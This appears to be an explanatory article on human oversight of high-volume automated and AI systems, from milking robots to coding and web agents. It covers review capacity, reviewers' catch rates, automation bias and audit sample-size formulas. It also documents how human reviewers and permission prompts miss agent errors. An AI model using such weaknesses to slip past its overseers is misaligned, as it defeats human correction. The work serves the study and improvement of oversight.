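# Human oversight of unattended AI systems making high-volume decisions

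## What is human oversight when nobody reviews each decision?

Human oversight of an automated system means that people monitor what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. Many systems in daily use decide thousands or millions of cases. Their decisions take effect immediately, and a person sees a few of them at most, usually afterwards. Milking robots work this way, and so can benefit and insurance systems, content filters, and software agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). This differs from the usual picture of oversight, in which an official or a doctor accepts or rejects a machine's proposal.

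At two in the morning, a cow walks into the stall of a milking robot, known as an automatic milking system. Nobody fetched her, because cows on such farms go to the robot whenever they like, up to three times a day on average according to *A Literature Review of Modeling Approaches*. The robot first has to decide whether to milk her, since it turns away cows that were milked very recently. If it lets her in, it dispenses feed, washes her teats, attaches the cups, milks her and removes the cups. Meanwhile, sensors measure the milk's yield, colour and electrical conductivity, and on some models its cell count, which rises when the udder fights an infection. The robot uses these readings to decide whether to keep the milk out of the food supply. It must do so if the milk contains flakes, clots or pus, which can result from mastitis, an inflammation of the udder. *Managing Mastitis in Automatic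 Milking Systems (AMS)*, by Pinzón-Sánchez and Reinemann, explains that staff look for these signs in a conventional parlour. *Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis*, by Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), notes that a robot has to inspect the milk, assess it and divert it if necessary.

On milking robots made by Lely, *Report 12* lists the udder-health alerts from the past 24 hours, with the reasons for each in red and a letter code for milk that the robot has separated automatically or recommends separating. Lely wants farmers to check the report every morning and evening, and lets them set the thresholds it uses. The alerts are signs of a possible udder problem, not diagnoses. By the time the farmer reads the report in the morning, the night's milk has already gone into the tank or been discarded, and a sick cow that set off no alert is not listed. A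 writer in Veterinary Practice observes that farmers with robots no longer see every cow in the parlour twice a day and have to work out from the computer where the problems are.

### Why full review fails

An unattended system is an automated system whose decisions take effect without a person reviewing each case. It is high-volume when it makes more decisions than the available people could review properly. A system can be unattended without being high-volume. One milking robot serves about 60 cows and performs at most 180 or so milkings a day. A determined person could inspect them all, day and night, but the farmer bought the robot to avoid that work. *Comparative Evaluation of a Domestic Automatic Milking System and a Commercial System* counts roughly 50,000 robots worldwide, which at the same rate would perform up to nine million milkings a day. No manufacturer could have people look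 at its share of those.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states that proper review of every item is possible only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. If a system makes 100,000 decisions a day and each takes 72 seconds to review carefully, full review requires 2,000 hours of work a day. A reviewer with six usable hours a day can review 300 decisions, so full review would take more than 330 such reviewers.

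The review share, f, is the share of all decisions that a person looks at, here 0.3%. The error rate, p, is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong. The catch rate, s, is the share of errors that a reviewer recognises among those put in front of them. If p is 1%, the system makes 1,000 errors a day. A reviewer who picks 300 decisions at random will see about three of those errors and, with a catch rate of 70%, recognise two. The other 998 go through, so an organisation that judges its system by the errors it hears about will count about two a day. Naito divides errors the same way, into Vpd that the institution observes and Vp(1 − d) that it does not, where V is the number of decisions and d is the probability that review detects an error. For a random selection, d is f × s.

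None of the obvious solutions helps much. Reviewers can spend less time on each case, but quality suffers. Naito reports that patent examiners whose promotion leaves them fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less valid on average. More accurate systems still make more errors if volume grows enough. Halving the error rate while tripling the volume, for example, raises daily errors from 1,000 to 1,500. Hiring only delays the problem, since if the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff postpones the day it exceeds capacity by 2.6 years. That last calculation applies to fields such as patents and court filings, where anyone may submit and volume can compound, but not to a dairy herd, where the barn limits the number of animals.

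*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that requiring a person to approve every decision doesn't ensure that anyone understands those decisions. Its example is software agents that write code. As long as the agents produce changes no faster than a reviewer can verify them, the reviewer's approval is based on understanding. Well past that point, the reviewer still signs but relies on substitutes such as passing automated tests. Adding more tests makes this worse, the paper argues, because each new result is easier to check than the code itself. The argument is based on definitions and schematic examples, not measurements, and it leaves open how far past the reviewer's capacity this change begins. The paper's practical suggestion is still sensible. It proposes making people answerable for whole batches of decisions, or for the system, instead of for individual decisions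 they cannot examine.

### Where the person stands

The common terms for oversight describe where a person stands in relation to the "loop", the cycle of decisions. A human in the loop approves each output before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the process and can intervene. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues note in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that this monitoring may cover every output or only selected samples. "Over the loop" is a looser term for someone who doesn't handle individual cases but sets the rules and thresholds, reads the overall results, and changes or withdraws the system. An unattended system has nobody in the loop for ordinary cases. The dairy farmer is on the loop when checking a cow from the morning list and over it when changing an alert threshold.

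Human oversight can exist even when nobody approves each decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. "Deliberate" means that somebody has the job, so a farmhand who happens to notice a limping cow does not count. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe, and a full set of signatures does not show that it has.

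The same framework divides oversight into layers according to what the person can change:

- Real-time oversight corrects single outputs as they occur, before they do harm. A radiologist who fixes an error in a machine-written report on one patient is doing this.
- Systemic oversight corrects the system from patterns across many outputs, for instance by retraining a model whose performance has drifted, or by changing the task or the organisation around it.
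- Compliance oversight enforces the rules and contracts that govern the system's use. A hospital's compliance officer might order retraining on the strength of patient reports.

These are roles, and one person may fill several. In an unattended system, real-time oversight covers only flagged cases, which the system or another program has marked to be sent to a person. Oversight therefore depends mostly on the systemic layer. Gaube and colleagues develop that layer least, although it matters most for the systems discussed here. They concentrate on real-time oversight, which they concede may be infeasible where many AI agents interact.

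In their account, monitoring at any layer means picking up signals, and it has three preconditions: the relevant information must be available, the person must detect it, and the person must interpret it correctly. On the farm, a rise in conductivity is available only if the robot measures and stores it. The farmer detects it only by opening the report and noticing the red entry. The farmer must then interpret "conductivity above 100 and a colour alert" as "probably clinical mastitis", which is the rule of thumb Lely gives. A failure at any of these steps leaves the cow untreated, but the remedies have little in common. Training, for example, doesn't help a farmer whose robot never took the reading. Intervention also has preconditions: a person with the authority and skill to act, and an available action whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

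Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person instead of the signal. Someone oversees a system effectively, they argue, if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the person can really change the system or its effects. A broken stop button fails this test.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it.
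- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out. Watching a fleet of driverless vehicles may be so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, and then this condition fails.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, and has no stronger motive to wave cases through.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with the right intentions. An overseer can meet the conditions to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much is enough in a given setting. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding out why an oversight arrangement fails than for certifying that one works.

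High volume first reduces the reviewer's epistemic access. Someone who reviews 300 cases out of 100,000 may have full power to overturn any decision, a clear head and good intentions, but still knows nothing about the other 99,700. On the Sterz account, that person is not responsible for those cases either. Romanchuk and Bondar reach the same responsibility vacuum by a different argument. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, then weakens access to the cases the reviewer does see. A good record makes this bias more likely, since people reasonably turn their attention elsewhere when a system is nearly always right.

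### Counting errors

Several numbers quoted for detection systems sound alike but measure different things. The invented counts below are for a robot that checks 1,000 cows for mastitis and raises alerts.

| | Cow has mastitis | Cow is healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 | 96 | 126 |
| No alert | 10 | 864 | 874 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a detector flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, here 864 of 960, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 30 of 126, or about 24%. It is low because the disease is rare, so false alarms from the 960 healthy cows outnumber correct alerts from the 40 sick ones. If only four of the thousand cows were ill, about 3% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. The error rate is the share of all cows that the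 detector gets wrong, here 10 missed cases and 96 false alarms in 1,000 cows, or 10.6%.

The figures are plausible. Bausewein and colleagues examined cows on 114 Bavarian farms and found that the most sensitive alert on each of four makes of robot had a sensitivity of 61% to 78% and a specificity of 79% to 92%. Farmers can often adjust the alert settings, but Pinzón-Sánchez and Reinemann explain that a setting that catches more sick cows usually flags more healthy ones too.

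Catch rate measures the reviewer's performance, not the detector's. Suppose the farmer examines all 126 cows with an alert and correctly identifies 84 of the 96 false alarms. The catch rate is 84 of 96, or 88%. But the farmer cannot find the ten sick cows without an alert by checking the alerts more carefully. If those ten have something in common, such as a form of mastitis that leaves conductivity normal, they make up a blind spot, which is a class of cases that a system gets wrong without any sign of doubt in its output.

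### What a review is for

People look at a system's decisions for at least three reasons, and much confusion about oversight comes from treating those reasons as one.

One aim of oversight is to correct individual cases. Flags suit this aim because the reviewer needs to see the cases most likely to be wrong as early as possible. The morning list of cows is a set of such flags. It cannot be used to estimate how many sick cows the robot misses, because it leaves out the cows the robot did not flag.

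Another purpose of review is to learn the error rate. That takes a random audit, a review of cases drawn by chance from all decisions, flagged or not. Only a random sample can show how common errors are among the decisions nobody looked at, so the audit is useful even though most of its cases will be correct and reviewing them will seem a waste of time. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, accepts that real-time review of every decision is often impractical in areas such as welfare and healthcare triage. But according to its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), sampling has serious limits: it looks back at decisions already in force, and people outside the sample may live with errors that nobody notices. Both are valid objections to sampling as a way to correct cases, but the delay does little to reduce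 its value as a way to measure errors. How much of either kind of review a system needs depends on the stakes, and EDPS (2026) allows lighter checks where the risk to people is lower.

Measuring how well a system performs and deciding individual cases compete for reviewers' time. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) sets out a procedure for fraud departments that makes this competition explicit. Reviewers audit a random sample of the cases that the system would otherwise handle alone, and wait until the true outcomes are known. The department then permits automatic approval or blocking only while the estimated error, plus an allowance for uncertainty and for the age of the evidence, stays under a set limit. Reviewers decide all other cases. The audits and manual decisions share one budget of reviewer time, so time spent auditing delays decisions on suspicious cases.

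An audit also misses the errors that its reviewers miss. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the errors they see, the audit will show an error rate of 0.7% when the true rate is 1%. One way to measure the shortfall is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real cases and count how many the reviewers catch.

Seeded errors test only for mistakes somebody has already thought of. Flags and larger samples may not reveal an unknown kind of error either, if the reviewer sees only what the system saw. A second measurement can, if it is made on every case, whether or not the system raised an alert. University of Wisconsin-Madison Extension's *Case Study of a Mastitis Investigation in an Automatic Milking System* describes a dairy farm that had not been testing individual cows' cell counts because it lacked a device to collect the samples. In September 2019 it found one and began testing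 the whole herd every month. Several cows had cell counts of 200,000 per millilitre or more, a sign of infection, but the milking robot had registered no high conductivity in their milk, so rereading the conductivity figures would not have identified them.

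## How often do reviewers catch an error that is in front of them?

The examples so far use an assumed catch rate of 70%. Researchers who measure how well people check an AI's work mostly find lower rates. Programmers fixed 39% of the hidden defects in a software agent's code. Employees of a large technology firm rejected 54% of a web agent's wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, clinicians reading knee scans were right in 67% of readings, and radiologists reading mammograms in 20% to 46%. These tasks differ too much for a meaningful average, but 70% looks generous, since the reviewers in each experiment had the faulty case on the screen and still caught less than that.

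Psychologists have studied three causes of such misses, mostly one at a time. Attention declines during a long watch, people tend to overlook what they are looking for when it is rare, and they check less themselves when they already have a machine's answer.

### Long watches

In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the alertness of tank crews, the operators were well trained and motivated, but they missed more and more of the blips on their screens as a flight went on.

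Mackworth reproduced the job in a laboratory with a clock hand that moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. People watched the hand for two hours to detect the double jumps (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Their accuracy dropped in the first half hour, by about 10% according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and later experiments with many other tasks showed that it is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes.

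Since the early 1960s, researchers have used signal detection theory to study what changes when observers start to catch fewer signals. The theory distinguishes d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well an observer can tell signals from non-signals, from the criterion, which is how strong an impression has to be before the observer reports a signal. To calculate d′, researchers take the distance between the average impressions that signals and non-signals make on the observer and divide it by the spread of those impressions. Suppose d′ is 2 and the criterion lies halfway between the averages. The observer then reports 84% of the signals and 16% of the non-signals. If the criterion moves up by one standard deviation, the observer reports only 50% of the signals and about 2% of the non-signals. The catch rate has fallen by 34 percentage points, although the observer can tell the two apart as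 well as before.

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace a long dispute about whether observers' criterion for reporting a signal becomes stricter during a watch or their sensitivity (d′) falls. Early experiments by Broadbent and Gregory pointed to a stricter criterion, while others by J. Mackworth and Taylor pointed to a lower d′. A simpler possibility is that observers look away or daydream for part of the watch and report nothing during that time, but this is hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter criterion combined with a lower d′. Several recent studies that Hemmerich and colleagues review favour a stricter criterion and lapses of attention. That would be mildly good news for oversight, because both are probably easier to change than a person's ability to see the difference. In Norman Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback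 on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

The finding matters more for people who monitor a live process, such as a fleet of driverless vehicles, than for most reviewers of automated decisions. A double jump of the clock hand is over in a moment, but a reviewer with a queue of benefit claims can take a break and reopen the file. A farmer who spends ten minutes on the robot's report after breakfast is not keeping a long watch. Even in live monitoring, detection does not always get worse over time. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. The same chapter reports that detection gets worse when events come faster, even if the share of signals among them stays the same. Raising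 reviewers' quotas to handle more decisions could therefore make them worse at catching errors.

### Rare errors

A well-rested reviewer can still miss an error because errors are rare. In 2005, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching an image are more likely to miss a target if such targets seldom appear, which is now called the low-prevalence effect. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports that rarity typically reduces false alarms as well as hits. This suggests that people demand stronger evidence before they report a rare target, and that they give up sooner if they find nothing. There is little reason to expect rest to fix the stricter criterion, since it comes from the rarity of targets rather than time on the job.

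*The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screened airport baggage for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of the ultra-rare ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

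Some of the rare items may also have been harder to see. An experiment from the 1960s avoided that problem by always using the same target, a slightly enlarged disk in a row of six, and varying only how often it appeared, from 2% to 36% of trials. Klein and Feltmate report that both hits and false alarms rose as the target became more common.

Players in the baggage study adjusted to how often each item appeared, not just to how often illegal items appeared overall. Mitroff and Biggs point to the same pattern in mammography, where about 0.5% of examinations show cancer but architectural distortion, one sign of it, appears in fewer than 0.05%. An automated system with an error rate of 1% may likewise make dozens of different kinds of error, each very rare. Its reviewers could become good at catching the two or three kinds they see every week and still miss most of the others.

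People sometimes miss a target because they respond too quickly, even though they saw it. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people searching for rare targets respond faster, and that in many of their misses they know a target was there but have already pressed "no". People caught these mistakes when they were allowed to correct their last response. This suggests that review software should have an undo button, but such slips probably explain few of the errors in reviewing benefit files, where each decision takes minutes and a slip of the finger is unlikely. The evidence on rarity also comes from people looking at pictures. It is reasonable to expect a similar effect when people read case files, but its size could be quite different.

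### Deferring to the machine

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, draws on earlier automation research to describe two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the system did not detect it. For example, a farmer might ignore a sick cow because she is not on the morning list. If the farmer instead treats a healthy cow because she is on the list, that is a commission error, which means following a wrong recommendation.

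In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for commission errors. Each read 50 mammograms alongside a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists were told the suggestions came from a new AI product, and believed it, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, this fell to 20% among the inexperienced, 25% among the moderately experienced and 46% among the very experienced.

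Those figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so they show how strongly a suggestion can sway a reader but not how much harm the AI did. Measuring that harm requires a comparison with no suggestion, which a crossover experiment on knee injuries provides. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each read the same 200 MRI scans twice, at least two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without it, to judge whether a ligament was torn. The clinicians' accuracy can be calculated from the published counts, separately for scans the AI got right and scans it got wrong.

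| Share of readings correct | AI right (91% of readings) | AI wrong (9% of readings) | All readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 88% | 77% | 87% |
| Clinician with AI | 99% | 67% | 96% |

The AI helped a great deal overall, and clinicians using it did better than clinicians or the AI alone. But when the AI was wrong and clinicians were the only safeguard, they did ten points worse after seeing its diagnosis. In 132 readings, a clinician who had been right alone accepted the AI's wrong diagnosis. These readings accounted for 46% of the mistakes clinicians made with the AI's help.

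This happened even though the researchers had shown the clinicians examples of wrong diagnoses and told them not to rely on the AI when its displayed confidence was low. Clinicians were misled most often in a range where that confidence was only 25%. The researchers later interviewed 20 of them, and all denied that the AI had misled them, so a reviewer's own account is poor evidence that automation bias is absent.

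The mammogram readers did much worse than the knee readers, and the experiments do not show why. The reason may be that the knee clinicians could see the AI's confidence, or that judging whether a ligament is torn is more clear-cut than grading how suspicious a mammogram looks. The mammography experiment was also unusual in starting with a run of perfect suggestions. Experience helped in both experiments. In the knee experiment, clinicians without sports medicine training were far more likely than the specialists to change their diagnosis to match the AI's, whether the AI was right or wrong.

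### Checking the work of AI agents

Reviewing an agent's work is harder than checking a diagnosis, because the agent delivers a finished product and the reviewer has to decide what to test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect that passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they handed the work over when they were satisfied with it.

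They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. The researchers traced where each review ended:

| How the review ended | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Further checks, but only generic ones | 23 |
| Tests of specific risks, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
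| Participant fixed the defect | 28 |

Laziness explains few of the failures. Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, but often their checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants fixed the defect in 75% of the attempts at this task but in only 8% of the attempts at the hardest one, so a single catch rate for code review would hide the variation between tasks.

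Participants usually could not tell when they had missed something. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 failed reviews, so an organisation cannot use reviewers' confidence to decide which approvals need a second look. The time they spent was a better indicator. They took 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved a defect and 5.8 when they did not, though some of the difference must be time spent fixing it. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were also somewhat useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, 10 said they had been more thorough on the one they caught.

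Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but frequent use of AI agents made no difference. This fits an argument that Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. As Dissanayake and colleagues summarise it, automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to supervise it, but routine work is also how people get the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. The first generation of supervisors can draw on skills from the years when they did the job themselves, but their successors may never acquire those skills. One of the 12 AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment said "my coding skills are getting rusty". The experiment does not test Bainbridge's argument, because it compares people with different skills at one moment and doesn't follow anyone's skills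 over time. It also had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

The interviews also covered permission requests, in which an agent asks its user to approve a command before it runs. Interviewees described approving commands without examining them. One said that, as long as the goal is achieved, "you do not care what commands or outputs the AI is giving". The interviews don't include an approval rate, which would be hard to interpret on its own. If 95% of an agent's requests are harmless, a careful user approves about 95% of all requests, and a user who approves nearly everything without reading it has almost the same approval rate. Telling the two users apart requires knowing how each responds to the harmful 5%.

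*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better display helps users catch errors, in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows the user a log of its steps. In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the users noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

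The second study compared three ways to summarise the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of its steps and 65% when they saw a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the format may not explain the whole gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Flowcharts are particularly prone to this problem because they can show a sensible plan but leave out the step the agent carried out badly.

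The third study compared the ordinary log with a new display that combined the checklist with links to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came from two correct answers they rejected only with the old one. With the new display they identified wrong answers faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale. These differences are uncertain with so few participants, but there is no sign that better presentation alone raised the catch rate.

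### Can a more accurate system lower the catch rate?

Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves. Its errors become rarer, so reviewers search less and demand stronger evidence before they object. They also have more reason to trust the system. One of Dissanayake's interviewees described this effect: after seeing that the system did a good job, "then I become mindless". And if a system is good enough to take over the work entirely, reviewers get out of practice.

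The rarity experiments support part of the claim. In the disk experiment, only the target's frequency changed, and hits fell as the target became rarer. There is also tentative evidence in the coding study, where participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If one correct task can undo the effect of a visible failure, a long run of them should leave very little of that effect. But the 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

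The experiments on AI-assisted work described here do not test the claim directly, because none varied how often the AI was wrong while keeping the cases the same. Errors were also much more common than in most working systems. Half of the programming tasks that passed the automatic checks at once had a defect. The web agent was wrong half the time in the third display study, the mammogram suggestions were wrong 30% of the time after the first ten, and the knee AI was wrong 9% of the time. Rarity can hardly explain why people missed so many of these errors. Reviewers would probably miss a larger share of errors if the system were wrong only 1% of the time, unless their cases were easier.

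Some kinds of review should be less vulnerable. Working at one's own pace removes most of the problem that Mackworth studied, but not the other two, since participants in the coding study set their own pace and still left defects unresolved. Clear standards help more. Participants in the display studies often checked the agent's arithmetic, where they could be sure of the right answer, though they then missed errors elsewhere in the same task. Training can also help. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people practised a detection task for several hundred trials until it became automatic, after which their performance stayed stable throughout the watch. Feedback may also work outside the laboratory watch. Participants in the coding study saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in those tasks to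 51% in the next three. Some of that increase could be ordinary learning, but one participant reported checking more thoroughly after an unexpected failure.

A more accurate system can leave more errors uncorrected if reviewers catch a smaller share of them, but only within a limited range of error rates. If people review every decision, the share of decisions that are wrong and stay wrong is p × (1 − s), where p is the system's error rate and s is the reviewers' catch rate. For illustration, suppose reviewers perform like the players of the baggage game. With an error rate of 1% and a catch rate of 92%, they miss 80 errors in 100,000 decisions. If the error rate falls to 0.15% and the catch rate to 27%, they miss about 110. Once the system makes fewer than 80 errors in 100,000 decisions, fewer errors remain than with the original system, even if reviewers catch none.

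In an unattended system, where most errors take effect anyway, a lower error rate is nearly always an improvement. But the lower catch rate makes the audit misleading. In this example, the measured error rate, p × s, falls from 0.92% to 0.04%, so the system appears 23 times more accurate when it is really about seven times more accurate. A manager who relies on the measured rate may then cut the number of reviewers, and will not learn of the mistake from the audit unless the audit includes seeded errors.

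## How many decisions must be checked to find an error?

In a random audit, the answer depends on the error rate p and the catch rate s. A review finds an error only if the decision is wrong and the reviewer recognises the mistake, which happens with probability ps. It finds nothing with probability 1 − ps. If the reviews are independent of each other, the chance that n of them all find nothing is (1 − ps)^n, so the chance of catching at least one error is

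1 − (1 − ps)^n

Suppose one decision in 1,000 is wrong and reviewers recognise 70% of the errors they see. Then ps is 0.0007, and reviewers must check about 4,280 decisions to have a 95% chance of catching an error. If they recognised every error, they would need to check about 3,000. The last column of the table uses a recognition rate of 39%, the share of silent defects in a coding agent's work that programmers fixed.

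| Error rate | Reviews for a 95% chance, perfect reviewer | Catch rate 70% | Catch rate 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 | 153 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 767 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 | 7,680 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 42,795 | 76,813 |

The formula does not include the number of decisions the system makes. As long as the sample is a small part of the whole, 4,280 reviews work as well for ten million decisions as for 100,000, so random audits remain practical at high volume. More accurate systems require larger audits. When errors become ten times rarer, an audit needs about ten times as many reviews to find one.

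Vets use the same formula to show that a country is probably free of a cattle disease. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* plans a survey that should have a 95% chance of detecting the disease if 3.5% of herds have it, using a blood test with an assumed sensitivity of 80%. The formula gives 106 herds, which matches the report. A preliminary field study in Bulgaria had found a sensitivity of only 59%, though later trials in Serbia and North Macedonia found 75–80%. At 59%, testing 106 herds would give an 89% chance of detection, and reaching 95% would take 144 herds. IPPC's *ISPM 31* (2008), the international standard for sampling shipments of plants, also allows for imperfect checks by listing the "efficacy of detection" among the quantities that determine a sample's size.

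Small samples are enough when failures are common. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that auditors question staff at AI companies to find out whether they understand the work AI has done for them. If 25% of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits chosen at random give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. For lower failure rates, they recommend also looking for signs of trouble. Their figures assume that the auditors never miss a failure.

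### When reviewers find nothing

An audit that finds no errors still limits how common errors are likely to be. If a perfect reviewer checks n decisions and finds no errors, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This limit is the error rate p at which the reviewer would have a 5% chance of finding nothing. It comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the reviewer catches only a fraction s of errors, the limit is about 3/(ns).

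Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, crediting a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the data were compatible with a risk of 0.4% to 12%. The 12% figure corresponds to a series of about 25 patients.

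If a team reviews 300 of 100,000 decisions a day with a catch rate of 70% and finds no errors that day, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.4%, or about 1,400 errors a day. A system that makes 1,000 errors a day would pass with no errors found about one day in eight. Thirty days in a row with no errors found would lower the limit to about 0.05%, or 48 errors a day, provided the error rate had stayed the same all month.

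One way to misuse the rule is to guess s, the share of errors the checker catches. Dividing by s helps only if someone has measured it on the kinds of mistakes that matter, for instance by planting known errors. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines AI agents that handle transactions, an AI judge reported no defects where human reviewers confirmed 23. The paper concludes that, without independent human data, a zero from such a checker puts no upper limit on the true defect rate.

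Adding up the upper limits for several kinds of error overstates the limit on their combined rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the rule of three is deliberately pessimistic and that the pessimism compounds when people combine several risks. Suppose 3,000 perfect reviews find none of ten kinds of error. The upper limit for each kind is 0.1%, and adding the ten limits gives 1%. But the same reviews found no error of any kind, so the limit for all ten together is also 0.1%.

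### False alarms

Reviewers also flag some correct decisions as errors. In the sample of 4,280, about 4,276 decisions are correct. With a specificity of 98%, reviewers would wrongly flag about 85 of these. They would also catch three of the four or so real errors. An auditor who counted every flagged decision as an error would report an error rate of 2.1%, about twenty times the true rate.

If the reviewers' own error rates are known, there is a standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive for AI judges. If a is the share of cases that reviewers suspect and b is the share of correct decisions that they wrongly suspect, then

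p = (a − b) / (s − b)

Here a is 2.07%, b is 2% and s is 70%, which gives the correct answer of 0.1%. But the result depends on the tiny difference between a and b. If the auditor assumes that reviewers wrongly suspect 2% of correct decisions and they actually suspect 2.1%, the estimate rises to 0.25%. If they actually suspect 1.9%, the estimate is negative. When errors are this rare, nobody is likely to know b precisely enough for the correction to work.

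Checking the suspected cases again is usually better. There are only 88, so a second review adds 2% to the workload. If the second reviewer also has a specificity of 98% and makes mistakes unrelated to the first reviewer's, fewer than two false alarms remain. But a second reviewer with a catch rate of 70% would also dismiss about one of the three real errors, so the second review should be more thorough than the first.

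Social media companies have the same problem when they measure how often users see forbidden content. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a system that Pinterest runs every day, in which an AI labels a random sample of posts and experts check some of its labels. They calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the AI wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless ones as violating, about half of the apparent violations are false. So when the measured rate jumps, Pinterest has the AI label the same posts again and sends experts the flagged posts that most affect the rate before it accepts the change as real.

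### How many errors happen before the first catch

The number of reviews measures the cost to the organisation. People affected by the system may care more about how many errors it makes before anyone catches one. If reviewers pick cases at random, their chance of catching any given error is the review share times the catch rate, fs. The average number of errors up to and including the first one caught is therefore

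1 / (fs)

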